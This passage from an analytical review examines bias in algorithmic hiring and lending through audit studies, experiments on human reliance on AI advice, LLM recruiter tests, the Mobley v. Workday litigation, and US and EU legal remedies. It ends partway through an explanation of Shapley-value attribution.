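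The health program was also unusually easy to repair. It had one badly chosen target, and the hospital's records already contained something close to what the program should have predicted. Researchers could use diagnoses and test results to separate real differences in illness from differences in spending. An employer without a good measure of productivity can't make an equivalent comparison. The 84% reduction is based on scores that the manufacturer recalculated on insurance data, so it doesn't measure how many more Black patients received extra help.

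Not every manufacturer would be as willing, and the researchers caution that their experience may not be typical. Mullainathan took the company's response as a sign that its choice of target had largely been a misunderstanding. Rambachan and colleagues, including Mullainathan, later suggested that hospitals and insurers may in fact have wanted to predict cost, because they care about profit, even though society cares about health. They add that some firms may even want to discriminate. An auditor could find the target of such a firm's model just as easily, but someone would have to force the firm to change it.

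Kleinberg and colleagues also limit their argument to screening decisions, in which a model predicts a stated outcome for each candidate. Large language models learn to predict text, which is a less clearly defined target to examine.

### Tracing discrimination to particular employers

Later work has weakened Mullainathan's other claim, that a résumé experiment can't show which firm is at fault. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) graded 97 large American employers on racial bias. They used data from an experiment they had first analysed in 2022, which sent out about 84,000 made-up applications, up to 1,000 per company. They aimed to cover 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county, and to send every vacancy four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white name in each pair. Applications with Black names received 7% fewer contacts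 overall, but the gap varied greatly between companies. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

Even 1,000 applications leave a lot of uncertainty about a single company, so Kline and colleagues sorted the companies into a few grades instead of ranking them from 1 to 97. Their method gives two companies the same grade unless there is strong evidence for separating them. When only two companies are compared, this means at least an 80% probability that one is more biased than the other. After accounting for each company's industry, they arrived at four grades, with about 5% of all pairs of companies likely to be in the wrong order. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade showed very small gaps. Kline and colleagues planned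 to publish the companies' names after peer review.

Discrimination in hiring is therefore easier to locate than the 2004 experiment suggested. But the method identifies companies, not individual recruiters or decisions, and it needs an employer with many vacancies. It would not work for the firm that filled ten posts in five years. If that firm used a model and had stored it, an auditor could run thousands of paired applications through the model without waiting for a vacancy.

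The results also suggest that biased hiring may be easier to repair than Mullainathan implies. In their earlier work, Kline and colleagues found smaller gaps at companies that contacted applicants from fewer phone numbers, which they treat as a sign of a centralised personnel department. This is only a correlation, but if centralising does reduce discrimination, an employer could make progress by changing who makes hiring decisions and how, without changing anyone's attitudes.

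The bias in these companies may not have been entirely human, either. The experiment recorded only whether a company got in touch. If software had already filtered some of the applications, part of the gap would have come from the software, and the contact data alone would not be enough to determine how much.

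## The view that bias belongs to the whole decision process

Kline and colleagues could not tell whether recruiters or software had turned down the applicants with Black names. Some scholars think this is typical, and that it is therefore unhelpful to ask whether bias is harder to deal with in models or in people. They argue that the comparison makes people look better than they are, and that people and models seldom decide separately.

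### The double standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics hold models to a standard of openness that no person meets. A loan officer, like the hiring managers in Kleinberg and colleagues' imagined lawsuit, may sincerely give the wrong reason for a refusal, mentioning income when the applicant's clothes made the difference. Courts tolerate much of this opacity. For example, appeal judges rarely overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was credible, because only the trial judge saw the witness.

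Zerilli and colleagues doubt that it helps much for committee members to have to justify themselves to each other. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords wrote that nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues see a double standard here and think explanations of a model's decisions should resemble the reasons people give each other, such as which factors counted and how much. If Mary stays in on a Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her decision without a description of her brain cells. According to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young (2022) describes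 for the British Psychological Society, people wrongly believe that they understand how others decide, which may be why they ask each other for less explanation.

Zerilli and colleagues also claim that bias is usually less deeply rooted in models than in people. They call a bias intrinsic if it lies in a system's structure or rules, or if an input has permanently changed them, and they argue that bias from training data is not intrinsic. This seems to conflict with their own account of training, in which the data sets the weights that make up the model's rule. Better data may still fix the problem, but only if somebody retrains the model.

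### One model and millions of applicants

The most serious reply to the double-standard argument is that one model can decide far more cases than one person. A prejudiced manager harms the people who apply to that manager, while a widely used screening model can reject the same person at many firms.

Zerilli and colleagues answer that some people also decide for millions, as when a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country. They argue that decisions with higher stakes need closer scrutiny, whoever or whatever makes them. This principle is hard to fault, but in practice it supports much of what the critics want. Supreme courts are rare and hear both sides before they rule, while ordinary hiring software can reach millions of people without any such procedure.

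Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied software of this kind. Their data covered 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning and risk-taking, and a model scored their play. To build each model, the vendor used the results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff as examples of success.

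Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and the models' recommendations violated it for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to these positions. The vendor's researchers had earlier pooled all the applications and found no cause for concern.

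Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended 4% for none of them, which is more than chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues found no such pattern in the experiment behind Kline and colleagues' report card, where rejections by different firms looked independent. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the experiment used made-up applicants designed to be similar, whereas real applicants differ and may be rejected several times for the same good reason. However, pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone at several employers.

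In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared model leaves more people jobless. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and every ranking of the candidates is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate comes last, and stays jobless, in two of the six possible rankings. If the firms rank the candidates independently, that candidate stays jobless in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. The chance is one in three either way, because the number of jobs is the same.

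Hedden and Raghavan count jobs, while Bommasani and colleagues count recommendations, so both could be right. The example also assumes that nobody knows anything about the models' biases. If each available model ranked some group at the bottom, sharing one model could exclude a whole group for certain, while a mixture might let some of its members through. Hedden and Raghavan accept this, but add that a single shared ranking may make discrimination easier to detect, since the outcomes don't depend on interactions among many different rankings.

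In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill answers Zerilli and colleagues without relying on scale. Hill argues that people are opaque in a familiar way, so their prejudices are fairly predictable. Models vary much more and change faster, and an opaque one may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. Hill gives no actual case, but the pymetrics results come close to one. The games carried no obvious information about race, and the vendor tried to remove bias from every model, yet gaps remained. This is a good reason to test models more than people, but a weaker reason to demand an explanation of how they work inside, because Bommasani and colleagues found the gaps by comparing outcomes.

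### Where a bias is and who is responsible for it

It is unclear whose bias those gaps reflect. The vendor designed the games and trained the models, but each employer chose which of its staff would serve as examples. On the sociotechnical view, institutions, data, models and users produce such results together, so the bias may have no single source.

Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, makes this view more precise by asking separately where a bias enters the process and who, if anyone, is responsible for it. Bias may enter when people choose the problem, collect the data, design the algorithm, build the model or use it.

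In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order but did not hire enough teachers in time. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons to start. The list of names was accurate, and alphabetical order is harmless for assigning students to exam halls if every hall has desks and paper. It did harm here because teachers were scarce. Stinson thinks it is hard to say whether the boards should have foreseen the problem.

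The British government's model for exam grades had a different fault. After the government cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic, the model adjusted the grades teachers had assigned to match each school's past results. If a school had never produced an A*, the top grade, none of its students could get one. Stinson attributes this bias to how the model was built, since the records were complete and it was reasonable to consider a school's history. One could also attribute it to the earlier decision to base individual grades on a school's record at all. Knowing where bias enters is useful mostly because it suggests a fix, and many cases have several possible fixes. For example, the Toronto boards could have drawn lots for the classes or hired the teachers sooner.

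Even when we know where a bias entered the decision process, we may not know who is to blame. Facial recognition has worked worst for Black women because the training photographs included too few of them. Stinson traces this to the make-up of computer science departments and to unequal research opportunities around the world, so perhaps no individual researcher was at fault. But Stinson considers a 2016 attempt to predict criminality from photographs of faces negligent, because its authors could easily have read about the failures of similar nineteenth-century research.

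In *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, Logg (2019) worries that calling algorithms biased lets the people behind them escape responsibility. If a model learned from biased hiring, its bias came from the people who did the hiring. Logg's main example is Amazon's abandoned résumé tool, which favoured words such as "executed" and "captured" that mostly men used. Logg suggests that Amazon could apply this finding by hiding such words from the people who read résumés.

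The mirror comparison fits the admissions program at St George's, which reproduced the preferences of earlier selectors. It fits the health program less well, because much of the harm there came from the builders' decision to predict cost. Even at Amazon, the tool could not show what had influenced the recruiters. If they preferred men, words that men use would predict who got hired even if no recruiter had noticed those words. Logg also accepts that an algorithm can magnify the bias in its data, which an ordinary mirror doesn't do.

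### Deciding with a biased model's advice

Kleinberg and colleagues' formula for dividing up a gap covers only the steps up to the model's score, but in many firms a person then makes the final choice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Their experiment, published in 2025, tested whether such a review removes a model's bias.

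The researchers analysed 1,526 hiring tasks completed by 528 people from an online panel. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates had similar qualifications. Two of them were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable, so that the researchers could discard the answers of anyone who wasn't paying attention. An attentive participant therefore had to choose either two White candidates and one non-White candidate, or one White candidate and two non-White candidates.

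Participants did the first task alone and the next three with recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers set a realistic level of bias by measuring three real language models, which favoured White candidates about three-quarters of the time. They also tested the opposite preference and extreme versions of both. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose two White candidates.

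| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations. They resisted extreme bias slightly. Some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had been unimportant to them. Extreme recommendations moved these participants' choices by only 4 percentage points on average when they matched a common stereotype, such as by preferring White candidates for high-status jobs, but by 49 points when they went against the stereotype.

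These participants were not professional recruiters, and they lost nothing by following the advice because the candidates were so evenly matched. Each choice was defensible on its own, so the bias was visible only across many choices, as with the lender's postcode model.

In research for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues instead tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions using fair or biased recommendations. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that participants were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. Fair recommendations reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it. An earlier EU Policy Lab account (2024) said that participants had largely ignored the advice, which is very different from what Wilson and colleagues saw. The two accounts are compatible,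 since people can follow good and bad advice equally rarely. But neither experiment suggests that human reviewers will reliably filter out a model's bias.

Testing only one party would have been misleading in both experiments. Wilson and colleagues' participants showed no significant racial preference when they worked alone, so testing only them would have missed the bias they later picked up from the AI. In the European experiment, testing only the fair system would have missed the gender bias that remained in people's decisions.

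Even with good data on both parties, dividing the blame is awkward. Suppose recruiters follow a model's advice in a random fraction w of cases and use their own judgment in the rest. Then:

total gap = w × (gap in the advice) + (1 − w) × (recruiters' own gap)

If w is 0.6, the gap in the advice is 20 percentage points and the recruiters' own gap is 5 points, the total gap is 12 + 2 = 14 points. The 12 points that come from the model's advice depend on the recruiters' trust as well as on the model's bias. If the recruiters followed the advice half as often, its contribution would fall to 6 points without any change to the model. In real cases, w may also depend on the direction of the bias, as it apparently did for Wilson and colleagues' sceptical participants.

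This matters for the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of some systems. Showing that a system unduly influenced its overseer requires knowing what the overseer should have decided, and people disagree about what counts as fair hiring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggests that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

### The model's share

A study of the whole process still has to examine the model. Stinson argues that algorithms themselves can be biased, and gives the example of k-means, a standard method that sorts data points into clusters around central points. Suppose the data contains a large, spread-out group and a small group some distance away, and the user asks for two clusters. The method minimises the total distance between points and centres, so it may place both centres in the large group and treat the small one as outliers. This can happen even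 with artificial data that no prejudiced institution produced. A simple change to what the method minimises gives each group its own centre.

Wilson and colleagues want to keep people in the process, but they conclude that the systems advising those people must be free of systematic bias, because reviewers tend to pass it on. They also note that independent audits of hiring systems are very rare.

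The model's share of the bias is also easier to isolate, because investigators can rerun a stored model, as Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out. Bommasani and colleagues did this with the pymetrics models to simulate what would have happened if every applicant had applied for every position. They found that every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model.

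## Whether those affected can notice and prove discrimination by a model

Bommasani and colleagues needed records of 4.2 million applications to find the racial gaps in pymetrics' recommendations. Each applicant had only their own results, which would not have pointed to race. An applicant who wants a court to act must first suspect the model, then produce enough evidence to require someone to answer the claim.

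### How people react to a biased algorithm

Even when people learn that a model has discriminated, they may take it less seriously than discrimination by a person. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies that tested this idea. For the main comparison, 770 Americans read that a technology firm hired almost no women because its first round of screening systematically rated them lower than men. In one version a human resources specialist did the rating, and in the other a self-learning algorithm did. Participants then rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations (d = 0.42), which psychologists usually call a small to medium effect.

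The researchers had started with 240 participants, found no significant difference and then recruited more, which can make a chance result look real. However, five further experiments on race, age and gender all found effects in the same direction. Their effect sizes ranged from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest came from the largest sample, 1,503 people in a roughly representative British panel, so the true effect is probably modest.

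Participants seem to have been looking for a motive. They attributed less prejudice to the algorithm than to the specialist (59 against 75), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. In another experiment, participants were about as outraged at the algorithm as at a human (5.83 and 5.85 on a seven-point scale) when its programmers were said to work for a company known for its hostility to women. Outrage fell to 4.96 when the programmers' company was run by women and paid both sexes equally. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, the gap in outrage was widest for those who said they knew most about AI.

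These reactions could matter in court. In the last study, 225 men read that rejected women were suing the firm for intentional discrimination. They rated the firm's liability at 67 if a person had done the screening and 49 if an algorithm had (d = 0.61). The participants had also read that such a claim requires discriminatory intent, which a learned model does not have, so they may have applied the rule correctly. Bigman and colleagues instead present the gap as a worrying consequence of weaker outrage. The study did not ask about disparate impact claims, which require no intent and are the kind people usually bring against a model.

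It is also unclear whether companies escape much anger by using algorithms. In one study, participants rated their outrage at the company before and after they learned about the discrimination. They disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, rating their outrage at 24, against 11 for a specialist. Their outrage then rose less for the algorithm, but it still ended up at 65, against 60 for the specialist, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

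All of these participants were bystanders. In the British sample, women's outrage differed less between the two versions than men's did, and the difference among women narrowly missed statistical significance. The people a model harms may therefore react differently from those who read about it. Participants also knew about the discrimination because the story told them, whereas Wachter and colleagues worry that victims of a model never get such a signal. However, when 230 people rated whether the screener had discriminated against women at all, the algorithm scored 80 and the specialist 89, even though both had done the same thing. Some people who see the pattern may be less likely to call it discrimination if a model produced it.

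People can be less outraged and still blame somebody. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, studied how 1,153 people divided blame among an AI system, its developer and the organisation that used it. In their first study, an AI system rejected Taylor, an applicant for a software developer job. Depending on the version of the scenario, the system gave no reason, cited a lack of experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. The sexist reason increased blame for the developer and the employer, but not measurably for the system. The kind of explanation accounted for 17% of the variation in how much people blamed the developer, 8% for the employer and about 1% for the system.

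In two later studies, a hospital's AI system gave a patient low priority. A discriminatory reason again affected blame for the developer most, though less strongly (6% to 7%). Blame for the hospital depended more on whether the patient died. In all three studies, an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed anyone.

Lima and colleagues did not test a human decision-maker, so their results can't confirm or refute a difference in outrage between discrimination by a model and discrimination by a person. Their results suggest that people hold developers and users responsible for what a system does. But blame rose only when the system openly gave race or gender as its reason, which real systems rarely do.

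### A bias that changes with the advert

People who suspect discrimination usually have a familiar pattern in mind, such as an employer who prefers White men, but a model's bias may not match that pattern. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small language models that anyone can download and run. Each model played a recruiter and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidate's profile included only a gender or a race and the fact that the person was looking for work.

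As most people would predict, women scored lower when adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive" (6.72 on average) than when they used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive" (7.53). Men scored 6.85 and 7.11, which is not a significant difference. Earlier research on human readers found that the more aggressive wording makes women feel they would not belong in the job.

For race, the researchers wrote 20 pairs of adverts. The adverts in each pair had the same job title, but one promised equal opportunity and fair evaluation, while the other asked for things like a polished style and a "seamless cultural fit". Research on elite employers has linked the second kind of language to the exclusion of ethnic minorities and people from poorer backgrounds.

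| Candidate | Inclusive advert | Cultural-fit advert | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi say the models favoured non-White candidates when the advert was inclusive and penalised them when it stressed cultural fit. The averages support the first claim much better than the second. Cultural-fit wording lowered Black candidates' ratings more than any other group's, but they still led White candidates by 0.09 points, down from 1.29. White candidates had the lowest average with both kinds of advert. Only Mistral switched from favouring non-White candidates to penalising them, rating them 1.27 points below White candidates when the advert stressed cultural fit.

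That one reversal alone makes bias harder to detect. An auditor who tested only the inclusive adverts would conclude that the models favoured minorities, and one who looked only at the six models' average would miss what Mistral did. A rejected candidate would find bias even harder to detect, since the same model could favour their group for one vacancy and mark it down for the next because of a few phrases in the advert.

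However, the audit was easy to run because it needed no access to the models' internals and the researchers could remove one element at a time. In a related test, the models played job-seekers and rated their own interest in each advert. Cultural-fit wording lowered interest by 1.60 points when the profile described a Black job-seeker, but by only 0.73 points when it left out race, so about half of the drop came from the racial label. Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest that employers test every advert this way before publishing it.

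The effects would probably not be the same size in real hiring. The profiles contained almost nothing besides race, while a full résumé would give the models more information to use. The models were also very small by current standards, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. And they judged whether a job suited a candidate, as a job board's recommendations do, rather than whether a candidate suited a job.

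### Conditional demographic disparity

If nobody can guess which way a model is biased, a claimant has to rely on statistics, and EU courts have no settled test for judging them. Wachter and colleagues found that judges had used two tests. In one, demographic disparity, judges check whether a protected group makes up a larger share of the people a rule disadvantages than of the people it favours. In the other, which Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance, they check whether the group makes up most of the people disadvantaged and only a minority of the rest.

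Negative dominance grew out of cases about women, who are roughly half the population, and it works badly for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white employees and 10 Black ones, and a rule harms all 10 Black employees. If the rule also harms 10 white employees, Black people are no longer a majority of those harmed, and the company passes. To pass the test of demographic disparity, the rule would have to harm all 100 white employees. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend demographic disparity, but would also make the comparison among people who share some relevant attribute, such as having applied for the same job.

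Call the attribute R. Among people who have it, let A be the protected group's share of those accepted, and D its share of those rejected. There is conditional demographic disparity if

D(R) > A(R)

Suppose a firm has two vacancies. Job 1 attracts 80 men and 20 women, and the firm's model accepts 60% of each group. Job 2 attracts 20 men and 80 women, and the model accepts 20% of each group.

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Men rejected | Women rejected | Women's share of accepted | Women's share of rejected |
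|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 48 | 12 | 32 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| Job 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 52 | 28 | 48 | 72 | 35% | 60% |

Across the firm, women are 35% of those accepted and 60% of those rejected, a gap of 25 percentage points. There is no gap within each job. The firm-wide gap exists only because most women applied for the job that was harder to get.

The same thing happened at the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. Researchers could not find a department with a significant bias against women. Women had more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In six departments that Wachter and colleagues reanalysed, women were 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. When they averaged the departments' figures, weighting each department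 by its number of applicants, women were 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, which slightly favoured women.

People can't decide from the statistic alone whether to compare applicants within each job or across the whole firm. If men and women freely chose where to apply and the second job had fewer places, comparing within jobs seems fair. But if the firm showed its advert for the first job mostly to men, the figures in the table would be the same, and comparing within jobs would hide the unfair part of the process.

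In the postcode example, however, the lender treated applicants from the same area alike, so the gap between A and B disappears when investigators condition on area. The same happens with any model that doesn't receive an applicant's group. If investigators condition on all of its inputs, they compare only people with identical inputs, who get identical results, so no disparity can remain. A company that could choose which factors to condition on could therefore clear almost any such model.

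Wachter and colleagues want courts, not developers, to decide which conditions are reasonable and how large a gap is too large. Their statistic measures only the size of a disparity. They prefer this to a test of statistical significance because, in a system that affects millions of people, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. These limits are sensible, but a claimant still has to obtain the outcomes and find out which group each person belongs to.

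### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit shows how hard it can be to notice discrimination by a model. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to recruit staff. He alleges that it discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026), and that it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

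Mobley knew that he had applied through Workday and that the employers had turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. But the timing didn't show whether the software had considered his age or race, or anything that correlated with them, and he couldn't know who else had applied or how they had fared. Judge Rita Lin still let the disparate impact claims go ahead in July 2024, because a plaintiff needs only plausible allegations at that stage, but she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

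The same ruling addressed who is legally responsible for the tool. Workday had argued that it was not the employer, and American employment law mainly covers employers. Lin accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the traditional task of rejecting candidates to its software. Otherwise, vendors and employers could each say the other was responsible for the decisions. In a court filing of November 2026, Workday still called itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

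In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. That July, Lin ordered Workday to hand over a list of customers who had switched on certain AI features, which no applicant could have gathered alone. The November filings describe the three features the plaintiffs challenge. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third brings up past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two different companies built them using different data. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and the company says each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them.

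Workday uses these facts to argue that the applicants should not be able to sue together. Bot Mutiny explains that, to belong to the group suing over age discrimination, a person must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. An applicant can hardly know this, because the evidence is in the records of Workday and its customers. Three years into the case, the same lack of access that makes discrimination hard to notice also makes it hard for applicants to prove they belong to the group.

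*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the age claim against Workday will split into individual suits if the company succeeds, and that a hearing is due on 9 March 2027. Each person could still use statistics about the other applicants, but would have to pay for experts alone to pursue a claim over a few lost job opportunities.

In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, largely because local managers had decided pay and promotions at their own discretion and no common practice linked the cases. A widely used model could be that common practice. Workday argues that its software is more like thousands of managers than one rule, because its customers use different settings. Records of those settings should help to settle which description is closer, whereas nobody could have inspected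 the Walmart managers' reasoning in the same way.

The latest ruling, in June 2026, expanded the case. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin let claims under California law proceed even for applicants who live and applied for jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, Lin had called the company's objection "odd" because it seemed to imply that Workday would instead have to obey the laws of every state and country. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants only because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

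Lin also let a claim proceed that the software rejects people based on "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. Workday denies all the allegations. It told reporters that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits, and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. Even if true, the statement about qualifications would not defeat a proxy claim, because a career gap can seem relevant to qualifications but also result from illness. The testing is more relevant, but its value depends on what Workday tested and for which employers. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

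This lawsuit has moved more slowly than the one Kleinberg and colleagues imagined, in which experts obtain a model and run it, but it has gone further than most. Claims Journal notes that more than 80% of American employers use AI in hiring, according to numerous surveys, but that very few people have sued over it. Experts suggest this is because many applicants don't know an employer used AI, and because suing over new technology is complicated. Both explanations are plausible, but the number of lawsuits, like the number of complaints, doesn't measure how common the bias is.

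### Who enforces the law in the United States

When victims can't see discrimination, a public agency that can demand records matters more. American federal agencies have largely withdrawn from this role in disparate impact cases. In April 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, filed a brief supporting Mobley's attempt to sue Workday. A year later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate impact the lowest possible priority. The Commission then gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

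None of this changed the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal it. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can continue, but they have to start with what they can find out themselves. The change therefore weakens enforcement most for the kind of discrimination that Wachter and colleagues consider hardest to notice. The Commission still takes complaints of intentional discrimination, for example from an employee who overhears a prejudiced manager, but it offers little help to an applicant rejected by a neutral-looking model.

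Some states and cities have instead tightened the rules for employers that use AI. According to Mills, a Connecticut law has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. This makes it harder for employers to shift responsibility to the AI, but a claimant must still show discrimination. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and to notify candidates that they use them, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Applicants who receive a notice at least know that there is a model to ask about. However, an audit by the state comptroller in December 2025 found that the city was enforcing the law badly. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

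### Evidence and explanations in the EU

European law gives claimants some help when an employer's methods are opaque. In the Danfoss case (1989), the Court of Justice considered a pay system that employees could not understand. It held that if women earned less than men on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. The women did not have to identify which part of the system was at fault. The same reasoning could help someone who has outcome statistics for a model but can't examine how it works.

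Rejected applicants may be unable to get the statistics they need to show discrimination. In the Meister case (2012), a rejected job applicant asked whether the employer had hired somebody else and on what grounds. The Court of Justice held that applicants have no right to this information, though a judge may count an employer's refusal to give any information as one sign of discrimination. That can help an applicant who already has other evidence, but it doesn't provide the figures needed to calculate conditional demographic disparity, which the employer may not have either.

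Measuring a model's bias against a group requires data on who belongs to that group, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on its list of specially protected data, so a firm can check for those biases more easily. The AI Act makes an exception for builders of high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. They may use the protected data to detect and correct bias if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must delete the data when they have finished. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

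The exception is useful because it removes an excuse builders had for not checking their own systems for bias, but it does little for people outside. Builders must not give others access to the sensitive data, so a rejected applicant can't ask for the records and repeat the check. The applicant would have to persuade a court or regulator to examine the results.

A person can more easily ask about their own case. In case C-203/22, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into that result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because the customer had to be able to understand the explanation. Showing how different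 personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

This right covers fully automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rule may not cover a firm whose staff really decide for themselves, and usually only the firm knows how closely they follow the model. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, even if the decision is not fully automated.

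This kind of explanation would help someone whose file contained a mistake, or whose age or sex the model had used directly. It would help the rejected southerner in the postcode example much less, because they would learn that the postcode affected the decision but not that the rule put B at a disadvantage.

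## Whether explanations show why a model treated people differently

European law entitles some people to an explanation of an automated decision, but a learned model doesn't produce one by itself. Developers therefore use separate methods that run the model on altered inputs and summarise how its output changes, without examining its internal workings. Language models can also write reasons for their answers. Either kind of explanation might help a rejected applicant learn whether race or sex affected the decision, but the answer can depend on technical choices that the applicant never sees.

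### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs according to each one's estimated contribution. The most studied version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among the players in a game. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, give the share of input i as:

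φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's average output when an investigator knows only the inputs in S, so the last bracket is the change in that average when the investigator also learns i. The fraction weights these changes so that the result is an average over every order in which the investigator could learn the inputs. The shares always add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

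In the postcode example, a lender's model approves 70% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% from the south, where most members of group B live. The average approval rate is 55%, so the rate for a southern applicant from B is 15 percentage points below average. An investigator can divide this difference between postcode and group. The model never receives the group, but including it in the calculation shows whether any of the difference is attributed to it.

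The calculation requires the average output when only the group is known, and there are two accepted ways to get it. The investigator can draw the missing postcode independently of the group, from all 2,000 applicants, which gives 0.55. Drawing it conditionally on the group, from members of B only, gives 0.46 because 80% of them live in the south.

| What the investigator knows | Average output, independent draws | Average output, conditional draws |
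|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Group | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Postcode | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With two inputs, there are two orders of learning them, and each has a weight of one half. For independent draws:

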